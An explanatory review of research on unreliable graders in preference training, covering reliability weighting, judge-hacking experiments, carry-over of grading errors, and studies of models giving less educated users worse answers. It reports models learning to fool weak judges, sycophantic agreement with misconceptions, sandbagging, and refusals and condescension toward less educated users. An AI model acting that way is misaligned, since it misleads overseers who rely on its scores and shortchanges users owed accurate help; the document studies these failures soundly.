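probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Developers look for rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula ignores who made each choice. *The Expertise Problem* adds a reliability term, β, that depends on the rater and on what she is comparing. With one value for each rater k in each field f, the formula becomes

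probability that rater k prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(k, f) × [r(A) − r(B)]))

If β is 1, this is the ordinary formula. With a larger β, the rater nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward. If β is 0, she picks at random, and if it is negative, she tends to pick the worse answer.

Suppose three accountants prefer a pH of 8 and one chemist prefers 6.98. If all four count equally, the best fit gives the answer 8 a reward 1.10 higher than the answer 6.98, because the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. If β in chemistry is instead 2 for the chemist and 0.1 for each accountant, the best fit gives 6.98 the higher reward, by about 1.22. With that difference, the chemist would prefer 6.98 about 92% of the time and an accountant about 53% of the time, so the accountants' choices carry little information. On a tax question, the weights could be reversed.

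Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, with four artificial teachers who were each reliable in a different region. A simulated walker scored an average of 259 when the algorithm picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it always picked the most reliable one. In the other task, balancing a pole on a cart, the score rose from 396 to 756, but scores varied so much between the five runs that this gain is less certain. The algorithm also had exact figures for each teacher's reliability, which a developer working with real people would not have.

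*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, applies a similar adjustment to language models. It changes the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than models trained with existing methods did.

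A developer can measure reliability by giving raters questions with known answers, or estimate it from their choices. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does the latter, but gives each rater a single overall score. An accountant who is excellent at tax and hopeless at chemistry would get a middling score, too low for tax and too high for chemistry. A score for each field would suit her better, and there is some evidence that the pairing of rater and topic matters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent a rater was, and that inconsistency seemed to arise from the combination of rater and subject. (A rater can be consistent and wrong, so this is only indirect evidence about expertise.)

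Even one score per field can be too coarse. The accountant catches misplaced decimal points in chemistry but always prefers a pH of 8. A β near zero would discard her useful verdicts along with her mistakes and treat those mistakes as random, although they are predictable. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes interpreting feedback in light of what evaluators believe. A developer who knew that the accountant relies on the textbook formula could treat her preference for 8 as evidence that the answer follows the formula, not that it is right. This requires knowing what she believes, and the paper also analyses cases where feedback like hers would remain ambiguous.

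### When no rater knows the field

If β is 0 for every rater in chemistry, the formula gives every choice a probability of one half, whatever the rewards. Any four choices then have a probability of 1/16 whether the right pH is 8 or 6.98, so they contain no information for weighting to recover. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gets the same result with a different method, which assigns each comparison a probability of recording the true preference. A comparison drops out of the calculation when that probability is one half. Without information from chemistry comparisons, the reward model would score chemistry answers using patterns learned in other fields, such as giving higher scores to confident prose.

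Raters who share a mistake cause more trouble than raters who guess. If four accountants all prefer 8, a method that estimates reliability from agreement will rate 8 as the better answer and all four as good at chemistry. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* why choices alone can't rule this out. Their method allows reliability to be negative, so it can reverse the verdicts of a rater who is consistently wrong. But changing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all the predicted choices the same. A reliability β of 2 with a reward difference of 1 fits as well as a β of −2 with a difference of −1.

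They resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most raters are reliable. In synthetic tests where this was true, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. If raters' reliabilities are specific to each field, and the rewards in one field are unrelated to those in others, the same ambiguity arises in each field separately. A developer with many good tax graders would still need most of its chemistry graders to be reliable. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that lets expertise vary with context, but it relies on a trusted set of examples to choose the final model.

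A model's prior training can sometimes make up for an unreliable majority of annotators. On PIQA, two of the three simulated annotators gave the same wrong answer 90% of the time, yet weighting annotators by their estimated reliability raised accuracy from 26.3% to 76.5%. The pre-trained model probably already favoured the right answers, so its predictions matched the reliable annotator's from the start. In a medium-sized model, the method reached 66% accuracy when it updated its reliability estimates quickly but 41% when it updated them slowly, because the model learned the wrong labels first. A model that is better at chemistry than its raters might therefore help identify which raters to trust. If the model makes the same mistakes as the raters, the developer needs a chemist to check at least some of the answers.

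## Whether training on model judgments moves errors

Model judges are cheap enough that researchers can repeat a training run many times, changing one feature of the grading each time. Hardly anyone has done this with human raters, but three studies from 2026 did it with model judges. One covered two fields, one used eight judges on a single task, and one changed the verdicts on a single kind of question.

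### Two fields and two judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric. They trained it twice in each field, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on the training.

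Before the training runs, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority.

| Field and judge | Judge credits, panel rejects | Judge rejects, panel credits | Highest possible J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.66 |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.57 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.84 |
| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0.85 |

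The paper calls the two percentages false positive and false negative rates, but together with the rate of agreement they add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts rather than of unmet or met criteria. The J values of about 0.83 and 0.76 given earlier for the weak judge treat them as rates and are therefore too high. If answers failed half of the criteria, the weak judge's false positive rate would be about 21% in medicine and 40% in science. Whatever the proportion,

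J ≤ 1 − (√a + √b)²

where a and b are the two shares. The weak judge made more mistakes in science than in medicine, while the strong judge did about equally well in both.

To follow what happened during training, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the model every 25 steps and looked only at criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

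Suppose the judge has just begun to credit both criteria in the rubric for Anna's condo, worth five and three points. If the answer only hints at the deadline, the three-point criterion, and all three panel models reject that credit, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The measure is cautious because it counts a credit as exploitation only when all three panel models reject it.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The two medical models also diverged on HealthBench, an outside test whose rubrics come from physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while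 the one trained with the strong judge kept almost all of its gain.

Whether training with the weak judge did more harm in science or medicine depends on the measure. The exploitation rate was higher in science, where the weak judge made more mistakes, but it rose by 26 points in medicine and 12 in science. The final gap between the weak judge's rate and the strong judge's was similar in the two fields, at 44 to 50 points in medicine and 47 to 56 in science. The panel also rated whole answers on a seven-point scale without a rubric, and by those ratings training with the weak judge lowered quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science.

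Even a clearer result would have been weak evidence. With only two fields, the one where the judge is worse has a 50% chance of coming out worse by luck. Medicine and science also differ in their questions, their rubrics and what the model knew beforehand, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting. An undeserved credit also doesn't always mean that the answer contains a false statement, because the judge can give credit for something the answer leaves out.

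The weak judge's mistakes also seem to have little to do with medicine or science. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when the answer met only some parts of a criterion, when it never stated the required point, or when it made a related point instead. The mix barely differed between fields, or between the weak judge and the strong one. A careful reader could avoid most of these mistakes without knowing the subject, so the study may show more about careless grading than about missing expertise.

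### Eight judges on one task

Comparing judges within one task removes the differences between fields. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school word problems. The judges saw each solution but no correct answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning first. Wang tested 12 pairings of eight judges with the two models.

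The main measure is how far a model comes to fool its judge:

depth = (later false positive rate − starting false positive rate) / (1 − starting false positive rate)

A depth of 0 means the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before, and 1 means it accepts them all. Wang measured each judge's initial discrimination by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. At its threshold, each judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start, so its starting J was 0.80 minus its false positive rate.

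The table shows the smaller model, which solved 33% of new problems before training.

| Judge | AUC | Starting J | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Depth | New problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.64 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.54 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.52 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.53 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
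| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.35 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.37 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.35 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 9% |

Models tended to fool judges with lower AUC more deeply. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the pairings as independent although they share judges and models. AUC also leaves much of the variation in depth unexplained. Depth ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 among the three judges in the table with an AUC of 0.83 or 0.84.

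Another possibility is that the outcome depends on how far the judge is ahead of the model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as worsening when the judge is weaker than the model. In Wang's data, the size of the judge's lead had a rank correlation of only −0.30 with depth, but 12 pairings are too few to show that AUC is the better predictor. Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance count against the lead as an explanation. In one, the judge in the pairing with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the experiment hardly tested a judge well behind its model.

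No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points at any stage, and several lowered it sharply. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress was due to the judges. (The smaller model's gain of 2.2 points was too uncertain to support the same conclusion.) Every judge started with a J well above 0, which should have raised accuracy, but J fell during training, as in the earlier example of undetected errors. Once a judge accepts 99% of wrong answers, its J can't be higher than 0.01. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar change in their checking program that accepted near misses, whose false positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50, leaving the model little to learn from.

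The errors that fool one judge often fool others. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained models against their own verdicts on the same kind of problem, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, using a strict acceptance rule, still accepted 55% of the resulting errors.

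If the pattern across judges also holds across fields, a judge that is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in chemistry than in tax would end up accepting more wrong answers in chemistry. Neither experiment tests this, since each used a single subject.

### Which verdicts carry over to new questions

Errors can concentrate in a field only if a judge's mistakes on the training questions change how the model answers other questions in that field. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured this effect in 814 training runs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the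 model on about 750 others.

The judges' acceptance of particular wrong answers had little effect on other questions. On training questions, a judge accepted the wrong answers of the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. Yue and Vance also divided the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions to measure how much other grading errors carried over.

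| Grading error | Carry-over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers picked at random | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| A strict judge's own rejections of right answers | 17–27% |
| Accepting wrong answers that the judges all tend to accept | 26% |
| Accepting long answers | 67% |
| Rejecting most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

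An error carries over to a new question if it depends on something the model can recognise in the question or in its own answer. The model can recognise that a question asks for a capital or that an answer is long, but it can't tell from a new question which particular wrong answer a judge would accept. A direct test found no clear difference between how much wrong rejections and wrong acceptances spread, although the table might suggest that wrong rejections spread more.

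Correct verdicts on answers barely carried over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared models trained with well-informed graders to models whose grader had been told no answers. Compared with that grader, an answer key, a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and a judge with the reference answer each corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions. A chemist who tells a model that it got one boiling point wrong therefore teaches it little about other boiling points. For facts of this kind, replacing an ignorant grader with an expert would change the error rate on new questions only slightly, so differences in grader expertise could do little to move errors from one subject to another.

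### The twelve verdicts

Rejecting a whole kind of question did much more damage. At its ordinary threshold, the judge Qwen3.5 9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones. Llama then learned to answer nearly everything and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, where the judge accepted only 35% of answers, Llama almost stopped naming the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Before training, it had known 187 of these capitals on a test list. Afterwards it replied "I don't know" to 98% of them, but to only 1% of the 65 present-day capitals it had known.

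Llama had correctly answered twelve questions about former states in the training set, but the judge had rejected eleven of the answers. To test whether these verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a grader that copied its rejections at a more lenient setting, accepting as many answers as were correct according to the answer key. They set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand and trained three models each way.

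| | All twelve accepted | All twelve rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Former-state capitals refused | 5% (runs: 0%, 1%, 13%) | 90% (runs: 79%, 93%, 100%) |
| Present-day capitals refused | 0% | 2% |
| New questions of all kinds refused | 8% | 6% |

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a causal test of migration. The starting model, the questions and all the other verdicts were the same, so the twelve verdicts caused the difference. All twelve answers were right, so a perfect grader would have accepted them. The 85-point difference between the two columns is therefore the effect of wrong verdicts on this kind of question, compared with correct ones.

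Fewer than twelve rejections were enough to raise refusals. In a stricter version that copied another judge's rejections, rejecting four of the answers instead of none raised Llama's refusals from 31% to 85% and Qwen's from 15% to 41%. The trained models also refused more than their judges would have. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

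Most of the strict judge's wrong rejections came from its threshold, so the experiment doesn't show that a lack of expertise produced the original rejections. The judge accepted only answers it gave more than a 98% chance of being right, and it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic after giving it 96%. It did reject more right answers on questions it was less able to answer. When it rejected a right answer to a trivia question, it could still answer the question itself in 67% of cases for Llama's answers and 81% for Qwen's, compared with 93% and 96% when it accepted a right answer.

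Neither model lost any of the capitals after training on Claude Sonnet 5.5's judgments, though that judge's threshold had not been tightened. When Yue and Vance held the judge with the reference answer to the 35% setting, training on its judgments also began to make Llama lose capitals.

Strict training also hurt performance outside the category of former states. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama refused to answer 83% of those it had confidently answered correctly before the training. The figure was 42% after training with equally strict but random rejections, and 3% after training with an answer key.

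### Why a jury did not help

Yue and Vance also trained models on the majority verdict of five judges, set to the same 35% strictness. The majority verdict separated right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did, but Qwen still lost 85% of the former-state capitals and Llama lost 95%. The judges were unsure about the same questions. When one of the four judges they compared rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Like Kohli's nine judges, these judges added few independent votes.

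A less strict jury might have done better, but Yue and Vance didn't train a model with one. If the jury had been set to accept as many wrong answers as single judges did at a middle setting, it would have rejected only two of the twelve capitals for one model and four for the other.

### Refusals rather than false statements

Both models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama answered correctly for 95% of those capitals and Qwen for 90%. Strict judges also reduced false statements. With the Qwen judge, Llama's wrong answers to new questions fell from 18% at the ordinary threshold to 0.4% at the strictest.

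Whether this counts as error concentration depends on whether a refusal counts as an error. Llama made fewer false statements, but it also lost the right answers to nearly all the questions about former-state capitals. A refusal is usually less dangerous than a confident mistake because the user can see that the answer is missing. Developers can still overlook refusals concentrated in one category. In the twelve-verdict test, the models that had lost the category refused slightly fewer questions overall than the others did.

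An answer key can cause the same kind of damage. On one set of questions, the key omitted many valid wordings, so it marked 37–39% of right answers as wrong. These errors occurred across all kinds of questions, so the models learned to refuse in general. After training, Llama refused 70% of new questions and scored lower than it had before training.

### A model's own majority vote

If a grader's knowledge of particular answers hardly carries over in training, a model might do almost as well by grading itself. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the model before training it. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". This method required no judge or reference answers.

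Across six combinations of model and question set, models trained on their own votes scored on average 0.2 points out of 100 lower than models trained with an answer key. They refused to answer questions about 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The stronger judge still did 2.0 points better than the vote, and the judge with the reference answer did 3.1 points better.

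The method fails when a model is confidently wrong. In one of the six combinations it scored 3.4 points below the answer key, because answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47% of the time. A stricter cutoff fixed this, but a developer needs some questions with known answers to find the right cutoff. If the model answered 8 to the pH question in all 32 samples, no cutoff would help, and the vote would reward the same error that the accountant misses.

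### When an accepted mistake spreads

Some mistakes recur across many questions, and a grader may accept them on some and reject them on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. Their checking program accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared a wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the number of accepted errors.

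By the reasoning behind the J/b formula, training should leave the balance between right answers and accepted wrong ones unchanged, but that ignores the effect of shared parameters. Because the update subtracts the average score, each problem that accepts the wrong answer pushes it up on the other problems too, and each problem that rejects it pushes it down. Let V be the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and u the share of problems on which it accepts this wrong answer. If the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every problem, and a push on one problem affects all the others equally, the net push is proportional to

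u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

Early in training, when 60% of answers pass, an error accepted on 70% of problems gets a net upward push of 0.1. Later, when 90% pass, the same error gets a net downward push of 0.2. The formula shows only a tendency, because real updates are less even and Li and colleagues found other influences about as large.

In the experiment, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers before training. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, and the model solved 97% of problems. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16.0%, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and the model solved 84%. With larger training steps, all ten runs moved towards the shared error, by an average of 60 percentage points. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number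 of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

Li and colleagues then started with a checker that accepted both a shared error and scattered ones, and compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. Accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the shared error than after removing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher with larger steps. Counting the checker's mistakes would not have revealed this difference between the repairs.

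This may explain why *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found no increase in wrong programs that passed incomplete tests. Gaps in programming tests are usually specific to one task, so few other tasks would reward the same mistake. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it on a full-sized language model.

### Larger models and open-ended tasks

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those people use every day, but Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Training on correct answers instead brought accuracy to 77.3%. Accuracy rose and fell in the same way in the earlier example, where right answers earned less than undetectable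 errors. With a weaker version of the judge, accuracy began to fall earlier. When they also trained the model to argue against its own solutions before the judge decided, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high for much longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger models higher scores, but the exploitation rate still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. They did not repeat the science experiment, so the two fields can be compared only for the smallest model.

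Tasks without a correct answer are harder to study, because researchers need another judge to measure how training changes the quality of answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the larger model gpt-oss-120b as its standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When models were trained with judges that scored answers without reasoning first, their scores from those judges rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained with judges that reasoned first scored highly with gpt-oss-120b, partly because they had learned to write answers that deceive judges. These answers also scored highly with GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where a Llama model with 8 billion parameters ranked above several leading models in creative writing.

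High marks from a second judge therefore don't prove that an answer is good. Liu and colleagues also found that the two kinds of judge agreed about equally with gpt-oss-120b before they were used as graders, but training with them produced very different models. A test of a judge on ordinary answers, such as Wang's AUC, may not show how reliable the judge will be in training.

Training with a judge that applies its rubric well can still make a model's answers worse if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the medical model with the strong judge, then had a panel compare its answers with the untrained model's. When the panel graded by the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were much longer and scored 0.85 points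 lower for accuracy on the seven-point scale. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and less than 9% penalised errors or other faults. This fits Wang and Huang's prediction that a model neglects what its graders leave out, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the rubrics would change the result.

Yue and Vance also looked for categories that judges reject in open-ended work. Two judges scored untrained models' replies to harmless and harmful requests in ten categories. The judges' rejections of harmless replies didn't cluster in any category, so Yue and Vance had no pattern for training to spread and didn't train a model.

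### Comparing the three main studies

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Wang | Yue and Vance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares fields or kinds of question | Two fields | No | Kinds of factual question |
| Compares better and worse judges | Two | Eight | Several, plus verdicts set by hand |
| Trains a comparison model on correct answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main damage | Undeserved credit, lower quality | Wrong solutions that the judge accepts | Refusals |

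None of the three studies both compares fields in which the same judge knows more or less and trains a model on correct verdicts in each field. Mahmoud and colleagues compare such fields but have no correct verdicts. Wang has correct answers but studies only one subject. Yue and Vance also have correct answers, and they show that training on wrong verdicts about one kind of question can make a model worse at that kind alone. However, their categories are narrow, and the judge's ignorance was not the main cause of the wrong verdicts.

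The studies seem to disagree about whether errors that a judge accepts spread to other questions. In Yue and Vance's runs, they mostly did not. In Wang's runs, the judges came to accept far more of the models' answers to problems outside the training set as well. For example, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller model, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell.

The tasks probably explain much of this. A capital is a single fact, but a solution to a word problem runs to several lines, so a model can learn a way of writing solutions that works on any problem. Yue and Vance found that a preference for long answers carries over strongly. They also trained with a KL penalty, which Wang didn't use. Without the penalty, two of Yue and Vance's Llama runs with a lenient judge fell from about 75% to 39% accuracy on new questions.

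On this reading, the effect of a grader's blind spot depends mainly on whether the grader misses a single wrong fact or a faulty method. If the accountant accepts a wrong boiling point, the model will probably repeat it only when someone asks about that substance. But the shortcut that leads to a pH of 8 is a method, which the model can apply to any very dilute acid.

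## Whether models give novices worse answers

Users, like graders, know some subjects better than others. In some training data, the person who asks a question also judges the answer. If novices approve of more wrong answers than experts do, and a model can tell whether a novice or an expert is asking, training the model to win approval could make it less accurate with novices.

Suppose an accountant and a chemist each send a model the same number of questions like the one about pH. The accountant accepts the wrong answer every time and the right one seven times in ten, while the chemist accepts only the right one. At first, 60% of the model's answers are right, and the developer trains it at 1/b = 2.5.

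| Illustrative case | Average reward, right answer | Average reward, wrong answer | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can't tell who is asking | 0.85 | 0.50 | 22% for both users |
| Model can tell: chemist asks | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5% |
| Model can tell: accountant asks | 0.70 | 1.00 | 59% |

If the model can't tell the accountant from the chemist, the accountant benefits from the chemist's judgments. If it can, the chemist gets better answers, the accountant gets much worse ones, and the overall error rate rises from 22% to 32%.

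Models will give novices worse answers only if they can infer how much a user knows, novices and experts approve of different answers, and training teaches the models to give each group the answers it approves of.

Models can infer some things about users from ordinary conversation. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked models to guess each student's politics from the conversations. The students rated 71% of GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses and 45% of Claude Sonnet 4's as at least somewhat accurate. Expertise may be easier to infer than politics, because people reveal it in how they word a question, but the study didn't test this.

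There is good evidence that laypeople approve of many wrong answers. For example, they called 87% of low-accuracy medical answers valid. But for such approval to teach a model to give novices worse answers, the person approving must also resemble the person asking. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, while a widely used Anthropic dataset asks crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. When a paid rater grades a stranger's question, her verdict depends on her own knowledge, so these ratings would not teach a model that novices are easier to please.

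### From sandbagging to sycophancy

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues reported that a model answered questions less accurately when they followed a biography of a "very uneducated" user rather than a "very educated" one, a pattern known as sandbagging. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) suggests a cause for this result that is unrelated to approval. In the text that models learn from, well-written questions tend to get better answers than questions full of typos, and a model may simply continue that pattern.

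Perez and colleagues had suspected that human preferences caused such failures. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters and reward models favour agreement over the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

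The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with a user's misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Difficulty meant how plausible Claude 2 found a misconception, so the result doesn't directly show that people made worse choices on topics they knew less about. The crowdworkers also weren't the users who held the misconceptions.

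Many answers could still be false after being selected by this reward model. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model they had told to agree with users, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic. With a perfect grader, about 25% would still have been sycophantic, because for some misconceptions none of the 4,096 replies was truthful.

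These results are about models agreeing with a user's stated belief, whereas Perez and colleagues varied only the user's education. Sycophancy can interact with the user's education, but a model can be sycophantic without treating novices and experts differently.

### Biographies before the question

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) is the fullest test of the effect of education. Perez and colleagues had not tested publicly available models. They also had not reported how their model did without a biography, so it was unclear whether one biography lowered accuracy or the other raised it. The new study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B with and without biographies on multiple-choice questions, 817 from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

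The biographies were short first-person introductions. One introduced Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist in Boston, and another introduced Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small Texas town, "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. Alexei, from a Russian village, had little schooling and also writes imperfect English.

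On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate with the less educated users and with the non-native speakers than without a biography. The largest drop was for users who were both, like Alexei. On the science questions, Claude did significantly worse with the less educated users. Llama's drop was only weakly significant, and only for the non-native speaker, and GPT-4's was not significant.

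Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in much more than education, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
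| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Education alone made a clear difference only for Claude. Its accuracy was about 2 points lower for the less educated American than for the more educated one, but for the Iranian users the gap was 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on science. GPT-4 showed no significant differences, though it lost 2 to 3 points on science questions in another experiment with less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Llama did worse on science with every biography, and the less educated American got better answers than the more educated one, so the drop seems to come from including a biography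 at all.

Claude may also have given worse answers because it was playing the person described in the prompt, which consisted of a first-person biography followed by a question. Asked how to invest and beat inflation, it replied partly in broken English and added, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters," as though it were the villager. A model playing someone with little schooling would get more questions wrong, even if it had never learned that such people are easy to please. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies exaggerate stereotypes and that people seldom introduce themselves this way before asking a question.

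### Wrong answers, simpler answers and refusals

A worse answer to the pH question could be a false one, such as telling the accountant that the pH is 8. It could also be a refusal, or a simpler answer, such as telling her that the pH is just under 7 because water supplies some ions, without showing the calculation. The simpler answer is true and may be what she needs. Approval could explain false answers if novices accept them, and simpler answers if novices prefer them. It explains refusals poorly, since users rarely like being turned away.

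The accuracy figures in the table don't separate refusals from wrong answers, because both count as failures to answer correctly. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In the three-country experiment, it was about 9 points less accurate with less educated Iranian and Chinese users than without a biography. The rise of about 7 points in refusals could account for much of that drop. With less educated Americans, Claude refused slightly less often than without a biography, so its smaller drop of about 4 points consisted of wrong answers. GPT-4 almost never refused.

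Claude could answer at least some of the questions it refused. It declined to tell the Russian villager which bombs release much of their energy as heat, but answered correctly when the prompt contained no biography. It also refused questions about anatomy, nuclear power and the September 11 attacks from less educated users from Iran or Russia. Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked replies by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users. A mocking reply can still be correct. In one, Claude accurately explained that Greek and Roman statues were originally painted in bright colours.

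Later studies disagree about whether less expert users get worse answers.

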